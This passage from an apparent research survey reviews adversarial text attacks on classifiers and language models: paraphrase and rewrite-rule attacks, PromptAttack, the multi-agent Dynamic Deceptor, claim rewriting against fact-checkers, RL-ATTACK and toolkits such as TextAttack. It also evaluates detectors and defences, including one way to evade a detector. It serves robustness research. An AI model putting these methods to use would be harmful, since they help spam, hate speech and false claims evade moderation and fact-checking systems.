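Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing. SEP-Attack sends ten queries, but preparing them took about 245 seconds for Yelp, apparently per review. When Formento and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 3 with SST-2, successful attacks averaged 26 queries with confidence elicitation and 171 with TextHoaxer. Yet the whole confidence elicitation run took 17.5 hours and the TextHoaxer run 6.5 hours, probably because generating and rating 20 guesses takes much longer than returning one label. Bethany and colleagues' attack uses at most ten queries per claim, but the language model that writes its texts costs another $0.30 to $0.50 per claim.

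## Rewriting the whole sentence

TextFooler and the label-only attacks that followed it replace words but keep the sentence structure. A paraphrase can change the word order, the grammar and much of the vocabulary at once, so it gives an attacker many more versions of a text to try. The main difficulty is generating paraphrases that keep the meaning.

### Paraphrases in a requested form

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that rewrites a sentence in a grammatical form the user chooses. The network learned from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences produced by back-translation. A translation system took a collection of English sentences with Czech counterparts and translated the Czech into English, which gave a second English version of each sentence.

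A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, then analysed both versions. In training, the network received one version and the structure of the other, and had to produce the other version.

The parser describes a sentence as a tree. For "She drove home", the top level is the whole sentence, the next level divides it into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and lower levels divide those further. Specifying a full tree for every paraphrase would be impractical, so the user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the tree. A second network expands the template into a full tree suited to the sentence, and the paraphrasing network follows that tree as it writes. Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, the paraphrasing network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier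 that had labeled the original correctly mislabeled the paraphrase.

The attack tries ten templates per text, drawn at random from 20 common ones, and discards paraphrases that differ too much from the original. It counts a text as broken if any remaining paraphrase fools the victim model. It therefore needs only predicted labels and at most ten queries per text, but it does not use the predictions to guide the search. The victim models were LSTMs for sentiment and textual entailment. Crowdworkers labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases for each row of the table.

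| Task | Source of paraphrases | Texts broken | Paraphrases that kept their label | Texts broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Templates | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation alone | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Entailment | Templates | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Entailment | Back-translation alone | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the two middle columns gives a rough share of texts with a valid adversarial example. The share is about 32% for sentiment and 26% for entailment with templates, compared with 14% and 17% with back-translation alone. Changing sentence structure clearly helped, even after accounting for paraphrases that lost the original label.

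However, only 51.6% of the network's paraphrases matched the requested template exactly, although many of the others came close. In a separate test, readers judged 18.3% of its outputs not to be paraphrases and another 19.3% to be ungrammatical. Back-translation alone did about as badly, so the templates were probably not the main cause. Some templates do not suit the sentence they are applied to. When the network had to turn "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question, it wrote "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

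### Rewrite rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also made paraphrases by translation, using French and Portuguese, but they wanted to find errors that a developer could fix. Their program first looks for paraphrases that change the victim model's answer. It then generalises the changes into rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's", and selects a small set that causes many errors, rarely changes the meaning and avoids overlap.

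Some of the rules are trivial, such as adding a second question mark. A question-answering model correctly gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but with the extra question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". That rule alone turned 3% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. For a model that answers questions about pictures, four rules together did the same to more than 10%. One changed "color" to "colour", and another changed "What" to "Which" before a noun. No training question began with "Which".

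The program was about as good as people at finding individual examples. Crowdworkers had ten attempts to reword each text so that the model made a mistake, and other workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. People succeeded in 34% of trials on questions about pictures and 25% on sentiment, compared with 36% and 26% for the program. When people chose from the program's five best suggestions, the rates rose to 45% and 33%. The program's edits were smaller, averaging 9 characters on sentiment compared with 43 for people, so this method is closer to word replacement than Iyyer and colleagues' sentence restructuring is.

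The rules still needed human review. On average, experts accepted 8.7 of 20 rules for questions about pictures and 17.3 of 20 for sentiment. Some accepted rules are debatable, such as changing "is" to "was", which alters the tense.

Because a rule applies to many texts, a developer can apply it to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining reduced the errors caused by the rules from 12.6% to 1.4% in answering questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% in sentiment analysis, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retrained models on the same rules used in retraining, so the figures do not cover other rephrasings.

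### Sentences from a generative model

An attacker can also avoid editing words by working in a space where nearby points stand for similar sentences. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator G that turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter I that turns a sentence into such a list. To attack a text x, they look for the list z closest to I(x) that satisfies

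f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

where f is the victim model. The search samples points around I(x) and widens the range until one of the resulting sentences changes the label. It needs no gradients from the victim.

The search keeps widening until it finds a sentence that changes the classifier's answer, so a classifier that is harder to fool leads to a less similar sentence instead of a failed attack. In one entailment example, the first sentence was about a man grilling and the second was "The man is walking his dog". The weakest of three classifiers changed its answer when the second sentence became "The man is walking by the dog". The strongest changed its answer only when the sentence became "A man is winning a race", which arguably still contradicts the first sentence but is not a paraphrase of the original second sentence.

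In a small study, readers called the altered sentence similar to the original in 81% of responses for an LSTM, but in only 58% for the strongest classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that sentences close together in the generator's space don't necessarily have the same meaning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small shifts keep the label, and propose comparing classifiers' robustness by the distance needed to change their predictions. This distance averaged 0.12 for the weakest classifier and 0.26 for the strongest. It is a reasonable way to rank models, but it does not establish that any particular example is valid.

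In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) generated adversarial texts without starting from an original text. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder compresses a review into a list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the review from that list and a chosen label. Training also keeps the lists close to a standard random distribution, so the decoder can later generate new reviews from random numbers.

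To turn this into an attack, Ren and colleagues added an adversarial loss that rewards reviews the victim, a convolutional network, labels incorrectly. With this loss alone, the generator mostly learned to write reviews that really did have the wrong sentiment. They therefore added a discriminator for each label, which learns to tell real reviews with that label from generated ones, and trained the generator to fool it.

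| Dataset | Discriminators | Attack success | Reviews that people gave the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| Short film reviews | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |

Success rates above 94% were therefore almost worthless without a check on validity. Even with discriminators, about a quarter of the reviews failed that check, which covered only 100 texts per setting. The writing was also poor. When the generator reworked one existing IMDB review, it changed "read the novel" to "love the book", putting a present-tense verb in a sentence about something that happened years ago.

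Training the attack requires white-box access to the victim model, but afterwards the attack needs no access and produces a text in 0.014 seconds. An attacker could flood a system with fake reviews without first collecting real ones. Such texts do not fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because they have no original to be compared with. Their validity depends entirely on whether readers agree with the label the attacker chose.

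### Why the family stayed small

On the TAADpapers reading list, the number of word-level attacks more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, but the number of sentence-level attacks, some of which add a sentence instead of rewriting one, did not increase. The paraphrase generators of the time followed instructions only about half the time and often lost or invented content. A stricter filter alone could not fix this, because it could only reject bad paraphrases.

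Successful rewrites are also harder to search for. TextFooler can measure the effect of each word replacement and keep the useful ones. A paraphrase changes many parts of a sentence at once, so the attacker learns whether the whole text worked but not which change was responsible. Capable language models eased both problems, since they write fluent paraphrases and can revise them in response to written feedback.

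### Asking the victim to fool itself

*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong et al., 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which prompts the victim model to write its own adversarial examples. The prompt contains the original text and its correct label, an instruction to write a new version with the same meaning but a different predicted label, and one kind of change to make. There are nine kinds, three each for characters, words and sentences. Only two, paraphrasing and changing the syntax, rewrite the whole sentence. Others add a typo, swap in synonyms or append a meaningless username.

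A filter rejects a rewritten sentence if it changes too many words or has too low a BERTScore, which measures similarity using embeddings of words in context. The strongest version of the attack tries several kinds of change and keeps one that works. Against GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 75.2% of short film reviews, compared with 33.0% for an existing set of adversarial examples. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the rates were 39.6% and 14.8%.

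The comparison favours PromptAttack, because the ready-made examples were built to fool other models and had to transfer to GPT-3.5. Some of PromptAttack's successes also have little to do with rewriting. Adding the username "@kjdjq2" made GPT-3.5 call a mildly positive review negative. Adding ":)" to another text also changed the answer, though a smiley can alter a review's sentiment.

### Dividing the work among several models

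Two years later, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested PromptAttack without its filters on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in *From Insight to Exploit*, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 1.2%. They attribute this to newer models' resistance to small changes, but the tasks also differed. Their texts were spam, hate speech, toxic comments and blatantly false political claims, where the evidence for the correct label is often much stronger than in a one-line film review.

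Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives one language model four roles, each with a separate prompt:

- The reasoning model explains why the victim gave a text its label.
- The "red" model turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
- The attacking model writes the new version.
- The similarity checker rates how close the new version is to the original, from 1 to 10.

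An attack succeeds if the label changes and the rating reaches a threshold, which was 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama. Otherwise, the red model receives the result and a new explanation and revises its instructions. This continues for up to eight rounds. Another version, Static Deceptor, drops the first two roles, so the attacking model has to determine what to change. Both versions need only the victim's label. On GPT-4o, the full version costs about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

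The next table gives success rates in per cent. In the first four columns of results, the attacker and the victim are the same model. In the fifth, GPT-4o attacks Llama. The last column shows how often GPT-4o's successful examples also fooled a classifier that was not used in the attack.

| Texts | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o against Llama | Transfer |
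|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5 | 74.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 | 53.1 | 86.3 |
| Other spam | 61.3 | 75.4 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 99.3 |
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| False claims | 100 | 100 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 72.0 |

The extra roles helped less than the design might suggest. With GPT-4o, explanations and tailored instructions doubled the success rate on text-message spam but added less than five points on the other tasks. With Llama, the static version did better on spam, but many of its rewrites kept only fragments of the message, and Llama's checker still rated them as similar to the original.

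Many of the successful attacks probably don't reflect errors by the victim model. In the published hate speech example, the attacking model was told to remove the offensive language, and it replaced a slur with "this person". It is reasonable to classify the new version as inoffensive. In another example, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which needs its own fact-check. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge such "neutralizing effects". They also found that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that rewrites of false claims sometimes added fictional scenarios.

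The high transfer rates fit this explanation. If a rewrite has removed the insult, any competent classifier should accept it, whether or not it shares a weakness with the model originally attacked. Similarity scores also suggest large changes. TextBugger and BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, but Llama's hate speech rewrites averaged 0.10 on a comparable scale. Sultana and colleagues argue that such measures are unreliable, and show that BERTScore gives 0.96 to two sentences that differ only in whether a project succeeded or failed. Their example is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't justify dismissing a very low one.

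They tried three defences. The first flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches gibberish but missed at least 77% of these rewrites. The second asks a language model whether someone has tampered with the text, and it missed at least 92%. The third paraphrases every text before classifying it. This undid 16% to 25% of the dynamic attack's successes on spam but at most 5% on hate speech and toxic comments. Paraphrasing cannot restore insults that the attack has removed, and a language model tends to soften those that remain.

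### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

Bethany and colleagues set stricter conditions on preserving meaning in their attack on fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. The attack uses ten queries and only the labels the system returns. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. Every rewrite has to pass two automatic similarity tests, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion has not changed, and a check on grammar and readability.

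The table gives success rates in per cent on 500 political claims. The last column is for a defence in which GPT-4o rewrites each claim in simple language before the system reads it.

| System | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions | Revised, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (commercial search service) | 14.6 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| ICL | 20.1 | 30.4 | 10.6 |
| Verifact | 35.9 | 40.3 | 20.8 |
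| ClaimBuster | 95.0 | 97.0 | 58.3 |

ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words, and it often reports that it has too little information about a reworded claim. Bethany and colleagues count that as a wrong answer, so the 97% figure overstates how often it was misled.

TextFooler and similar word-level attacks stayed below 4% on the three modern systems. Bethany and colleagues' own attack did much better even with fixed instructions, so they credit rewriting for most of their lead. But that version could still test its texts on the real system, while the word-level attacks had to use a surrogate. A label-only word-level attack with the same ten queries would have been a fairer comparison.

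Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, at about college level instead of eighth grade. They also used more hedges, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Longer and more complicated wording can leave a claim's meaning intact, and the success of the simplification defence suggests that this wording confused the systems. Hedges are more troubling because they can turn a false statement that something happened into a true statement that it reportedly happened. Three annotators helped the researchers set their similarity thresholds, but the annotators judged a separate set of rewrites, not the successful attacks.

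### Training the attacker on the victim's answers

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to learn a particular victim model's weaknesses in advance, whereas language models that follow written feedback start afresh with every text. The attack is score-based and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

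The attacker is a BERT model that suggests replacement tokens. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions and receives the reward

α × (fall in the probability of the correct label) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the original)

Training then raises the probability of the replacements in proportion to their reward. To attack a new text, the program ranks tokens as TextFooler does, takes the three most important, and tries up to 40 suggestions for each until the label changes. The method replaces individual words, as BERT-Attack does, rather than rewriting sentences, but its source of candidates is trained with this reward.

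On three textual entailment tests, RL-ATTACK reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using 13 to 16 queries per text. An untrained version, which used BERT's ordinary suggestions, reduced it to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so training helped, but most of the reduction occurred without it. The query counts exclude queries made during training, which an attacker might also have to make.

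The final version set α to 1, which removed similarity from the reward. In one published success, the program changes "people." to "peopleg". A reader would hardly notice, but no rule stops the program from choosing a word that changes the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set no limit on bad grammar either.

They report changing 5.1% of tokens on SNLI, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. The sentence under attack averages about eight words, so replacing even one should change about 12% of it. The 5.1% figure probably also counts the unaltered first sentence, in which case the two percentages are not comparable.

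The same training method also produced an attacker for chat models that refuse harmful requests. It did better than the untrained version in all six tests, but by less than half a percentage point in one of them.

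## TextAttack and the assembly of attacks from parts

RL-ATTACK ranks tokens as TextFooler does and, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidates from BERT. Many attacks recombine parts of earlier ones in this way, and the TextAttack library makes this easy. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built it to make attacks easier to compare. Each published attack had its own code, researchers tested on different texts and victim models, and papers often omitted small details needed to repeat the work.

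### The four parts of an attack

In TextAttack, an attack consists of a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The goal function checks whether a changed text has achieved the aim, such as getting any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and scores how close the text has come. The transformation proposes changes, for example by replacing a word with each of its neighbours in a table of embeddings. The constraints remove proposals that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method chooses which of the remaining texts to try on the victim model and which to change further.

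The table describes TextFooler and BAE in these terms, using the library's settings.

| Part | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Up to 50 neighbours in the adjusted embeddings | Up to 50 BERT guesses for the masked word |
| Search method | Greedy, in order of importance by deletion | Greedy, in order of importance by deletion |
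| Shared constraints | Same part of speech, similar sentence, no stop words, no word changed twice | Same part of speech, similar sentence, no stop words, no word changed twice |
| Other constraints | Word similarity of at least 0.5; in entailment, changes to the second sentence only | None |

TextFooler and BAE differ mainly in where their candidates come from, but BAE's sentence check is also stricter. The encoder represents each text as a direction in space. TextFooler allows the two texts being compared to be about 29 degrees apart, and BAE allows about 21. BAE compares each new text with the original, while the library's TextFooler follows its paper's pseudocode and compares it with the text as altered so far. Both skip the check for texts of fewer than 15 words, which exempts many short film reviews.

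Because of such settings, an attack in the library can differ from the published attack of the same name. The TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, whereas TextAttack uses 0.5. The library's version of BAE replaces words but does not insert new ones, although insertions made the original much more effective.

### Sixty attacks from twelve parts

The 2020 TextAttack paper describes reimplementations of 16 published attacks. Half use a greedy search that changes words in order of importance, and six take candidate replacement words from the same adjusted embeddings as TextFooler.

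With so much in common, new attacks are cheap to build. Five transformations, four search methods and three sets of constraints give

5 × 4 × 3 = 60

attacks for a single goal function, and a sixth transformation would add 12 more. TextAttack's documentation shows how to build one with a single command, which combines WordNet synonyms, a greedy search and limits on how much of the text may change.

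A high success rate proves little by itself about a new combination. The rate may have risen because the search or the candidates are better, or because the constraints let through more texts that a reader would reject. For this reason, the documentation advises against directly comparing the library's ready-made attacks.

Reproducing an attack can give a different result. Against BERT on the short film reviews in MR, TextFooler's success rate was 88.7% in TextAttack and 86.7% in the original paper, while BAE's was 61.5% in TextAttack and 48.3% in the original paper. Morris and colleagues do not explain the gap for BAE. The genetic attack against an LSTM succeeded on 73.0% of IMDB reviews in TextAttack, compared with 97.0% in the original paper. They expected this lower rate because TextAttack uses a faster version of the attack with a stricter check on how well a word fits its context.

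TextAttack is still in use and had a new release in August 2026. Its documentation now lists 24 attacks, including versions for French, Spanish and Chinese. The most recent published attack dates from 2023. The list includes no label-only attacks on classifiers, such as TextHoaxer or HQA-Attack, and no attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

### OpenAttack

The Tsinghua University group behind the TAADpapers reading list released a second toolkit, *OpenAttack* (2020), four months after TextAttack. It began with 12 attacks and had 15 when the paper was revised in 2021. Three of these work on whole sentences: the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues, the rewriting method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and the sentence generator of Zhao and colleagues. Such attacks fit poorly with TextAttack's usual procedure of ranking words and replacing them one at a time.

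OpenAttack also supports both English and Chinese and can attack several texts in parallel. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes TextAttack's design as more rigorous and OpenAttack's as more flexible. When members of the TextAttack team adapted English attacks to Chinese in 2023, they needed a new dictionary, suitable constraints, and a way to divide the text into words, which Chinese does not separate with spaces.

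The OpenAttack paper compares all 15 attacks against BERT on 1,000 film review sentences, with at most 500 queries per text. Each attack keeps its default settings because the attacks are too different to share many constraints. The comparison is useful for checking that the code works, but it cannot show which search method or source of candidates is best.

### How much the search method matters

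If each of the W words in a text has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with ten replacements per word has about 7 × 10²⁰, so every attack needs a search method that tries only some of them. Papers often present a new search method as their main contribution, but many also change the candidate replacements or the constraints.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used TextAttack to separate these effects. They ran each search method on BERT and an LSTM with three fixed combinations of candidates and constraints. The candidates came from the adjusted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet, and every similarity threshold was 0.9. The table gives success rates against BERT on MR with no query limit. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attack with WordNet.

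| Search method | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 24 |
| Importance by deletion (TextFooler) | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 40 |
| Importance by saliency and effect (PWWS) | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy over all words | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% | 1,063 |
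| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the search method has a modest effect on success. Their main results mostly support this. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidates, the median gap in success rate between the best and worst search methods was 10.5 points, though with HowNet's candidates the best method beat the worst by 34 points. Candidates and constraints mattered more. With the search method, model and dataset held fixed, the highest and lowest success rates among the three sets of candidates and constraints were always more than 35 points apart.

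Replacing TextFooler's search and candidates with those of the HowNet attack raises the success rate in this table from 17.0% to 82.4%, or by 65 points. Changing only the search adds about 5 points. Changing only the candidates adds 37, and the new search then adds another 29. Search therefore accounts for about 5 to 29 of the 65 points, depending on which change is made first. The gain from the candidates may not all be progress, because some of HowNet's substitutes change the meaning, such as "cheese" for "pie".

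The methods that used many queries improved little on beam search. Particle swarm optimisation used about six times as many queries as beam search, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm did better than beam search in just one of the 15 combinations, though it used more queries in 11.

When Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text, random order did almost as well as TextFooler's ranking on MR. Jin and colleagues had found ranking essential, but they held the share of changed words fixed. Ranking mainly reduces the number of changes. On Yelp, with candidates from the embeddings, random order changed 8.2% of the words, ranking by deletion 6.9% and beam search 3.2%.

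Yoo and colleagues also measured success at budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On reviews, methods that rank the words only once did best with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking the words once for longer texts, because the number of queries beam search needs grows with the square of the text's length.

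### The attacks that defence papers use

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents a detector for texts with replaced words. It uses part of ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot which words in a text another model has replaced. The detector hides the five tokens most likely to have been replaced and measures how much the victim model's confidence in its answer changes. If the change is more than about 0.3, the detector marks the text as adversarial. The method needs only two queries to the victim model and no examples of attacks.

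The test texts came from a 2022 benchmark generated in TextAttack with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and grammar. The table gives the AUC on AG's News as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Adjusted TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the text under GPT-2 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Replacing rare words (FGWS) | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
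| Deleting each word in turn (WDR) | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |

RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while WDR took 384 seconds. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean texts, it caught at least 96% of adversarial ones in every test. That false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If ten of every 1,000 texts were adversarial, the detector would flag about ten adversarial texts and 99 clean ones.

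Although all four attacks replace single words, rank them by importance and need the victim model's probabilities, the two weaker detectors lost around 20 points when the attack changed. A test on TextFooler alone would therefore have overstated their performance. Zhu and colleagues leave out misspellings because spell checkers often catch them, and sentence-level attacks because of low success rates and poor similarity to the original text. The newer rewriting attacks on fact-checking systems make the case for excluding sentence-level attacks less convincing.

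The benchmark texts also predate the detector, so no attack in the test was designed to evade it. An attacker could add ELECTRA's score to TextAttack as a constraint, limiting the search to replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural. Zhu and colleagues' main results do not show how well the detector would work against such an attack.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared defences on six datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase, entailment and commonsense questions. They say they chose three attacks but name only two, TextFooler and TextBugger, which they ran with TextAttack's default settings. They explain that they used such old attacks because TextAttack had only methods from before 2021 and OpenAttack only methods up to 2020.

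Their main finding is that temperature scaling during training protects models better than adversarial training. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides the scores by a number, here 10, which makes the probabilities more even. The adversarial training methods in the comparison slightly shift the word embeddings instead of replacing words. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film review sentences.

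| Training | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial (TAVAT) | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% |
| Fixed temperature (TTSO) | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| Variable temperature (TTSO++) | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

Temperature scaling added only about 10% to training time, while PGD multiplied it by four to ten. On commonsense questions it helped much less, raising accuracy under attack by about one point with the fixed temperature and three to five with the variable one. The variable temperature, Wang and Lin's own contribution, probably matters little on film reviews. With two labels, their formula only moves the temperature between 10 and about 10.35, so its small lead there may be ordinary variation between training runs.

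The choice of attacks raises a larger doubt, because TextFooler and TextBugger both choose their edits using small changes in the victim model's probabilities. A model whose probabilities hardly change can defeat them while remaining just as vulnerable to the right replacement. Wang and Lin discuss this "illusion of robustness" and argue that temperature scaling corrects it, but two attacks that both depend on probabilities are a weak test of that claim, and a label-only attack would be more informative.

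### Many attacks, few in use

Researchers have published far more attacks than defence papers use. TAADpapers listed 52 attack papers in spring 2021, and dozens more have appeared since. The two defence papers use only five attacks in total, all first published between 2018 and 2020. Two papers are a small sample, but Wang and Lin cite nine others from 2022 to 2024 to show that their choice of attacks is standard.

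Researchers keep using familiar attacks largely because they are convenient. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes how a team preparing for a contest in generating adversarial texts selected methods from those available in TextAttack and OpenAttack. Using an attack outside the toolkits takes a defence researcher extra work. Familiar attacks also at least allow a new defence to be compared with earlier ones tested on the same texts.

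A defence paper does not need to run dozens of attacks, because so many published ones share parts. Four could cover a good deal if one misspelled words, one replaced words using the model's output probabilities, one used only its predicted labels and one rewrote whole sentences. The four attacks used to test RTD-Guard differ mainly in their candidate words and constraints, so strong results on all of them are closer to one success than to four independent ones.

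## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

TextFooler, BAE and similar attacks enforce their constraints automatically, and the papers that introduced them included only small checks with human readers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked readers a more pointed question in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that many of the changes did not preserve meaning.

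Keeping a text's meaning is a stricter standard than validity, since an altered review can say something different and still deserve its original label.

### What readers said about two synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues had said that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, and Alzantot and colleagues had reported that readers found the genetic attack's texts similar to the originals.

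Morris and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge each of 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset. The workers saw the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

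The wording of the question affects how judges rate similarity of meaning. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked how similar two texts are will give a high rating if most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. Judges also disagreed on the question Morris and colleagues used, with only about five of the ten, on average, choosing the most common answer.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples.

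Readers also guessed whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered, and were right 69.2% of the time. They mistook 43% of the reviews altered by TextFooler for real ones, and thought 19% of the originals had been altered.

### How a similarity score can miss a reversal

One negative review in the study calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The new text describes the film as memorable, so the new prediction is at least defensible.

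TextFooler compares "hardly" and "just" outside the sentence, using one embedding for each word. The two can be close in meaning, as in "I had hardly sat down" and "I had just sat down". Before "memorable", however, only "hardly" acts as a negation. Both words are adverbs, so the part-of-speech rule does not block the swap. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence-similarity check for texts this short, and the check might miss the change anyway because seven of the eight words are the same.

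Searching for a wrong label makes changes in meaning more common, because the attack tries many candidates and a word that reverses the meaning is especially likely to change the model's answer. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a 2020 paper, treats these cases as errors in the constraint meant to preserve meaning, and explores attacking such constraints directly.

### Stricter thresholds

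Morris and colleagues then built an adjusted TextFooler with limits based on readers' judgements. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, the level at which readers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The adjusted attack uses a different sentence encoder from the original, so the two sentence-similarity thresholds are not directly comparable. It also rejects any change that adds an error the grammar checker can detect.

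| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. On Yelp, removing that rule raised the rate from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence rule instead raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar rule raised it to only 5.8%.

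The remaining successes include some clear errors by the model. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films".

A strict similarity threshold also rejects acceptable changes, so the low success rates don't show that valid examples are rare. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, where they found that readers accepted some substitutions with similarity scores well below the new limits.

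Hauser and colleagues also found that much of TextFooler's success depends on checking each new version of a text against the previous version instead of the original. They reran the attack, comparing every version with the original, and then raised the thresholds.

| TextFooler's settings | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (word 0.5, sentence 0.88) | 85.0% | 90.5% |
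| No sentence check | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word 0.8, sentence 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The standard sentence check was therefore barely stricter than no check. Comparing with the original, at the same thresholds, removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks on AG's News.

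Morris and colleagues also used the stricter constraints to compare search methods fairly. On the MR dataset, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 10.6%. Under TextFooler's original constraints, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser constraints, but its search does take far less computation.

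TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from the MR training set, and the adjusted attack produced 825 better ones. In this study, adding either set to the training data had no significant effect on how well BERT resisted the attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a small benefit, but Morris and colleagues found large differences between training runs and suggest that the earlier result came from a single run.

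### One substitution at a time

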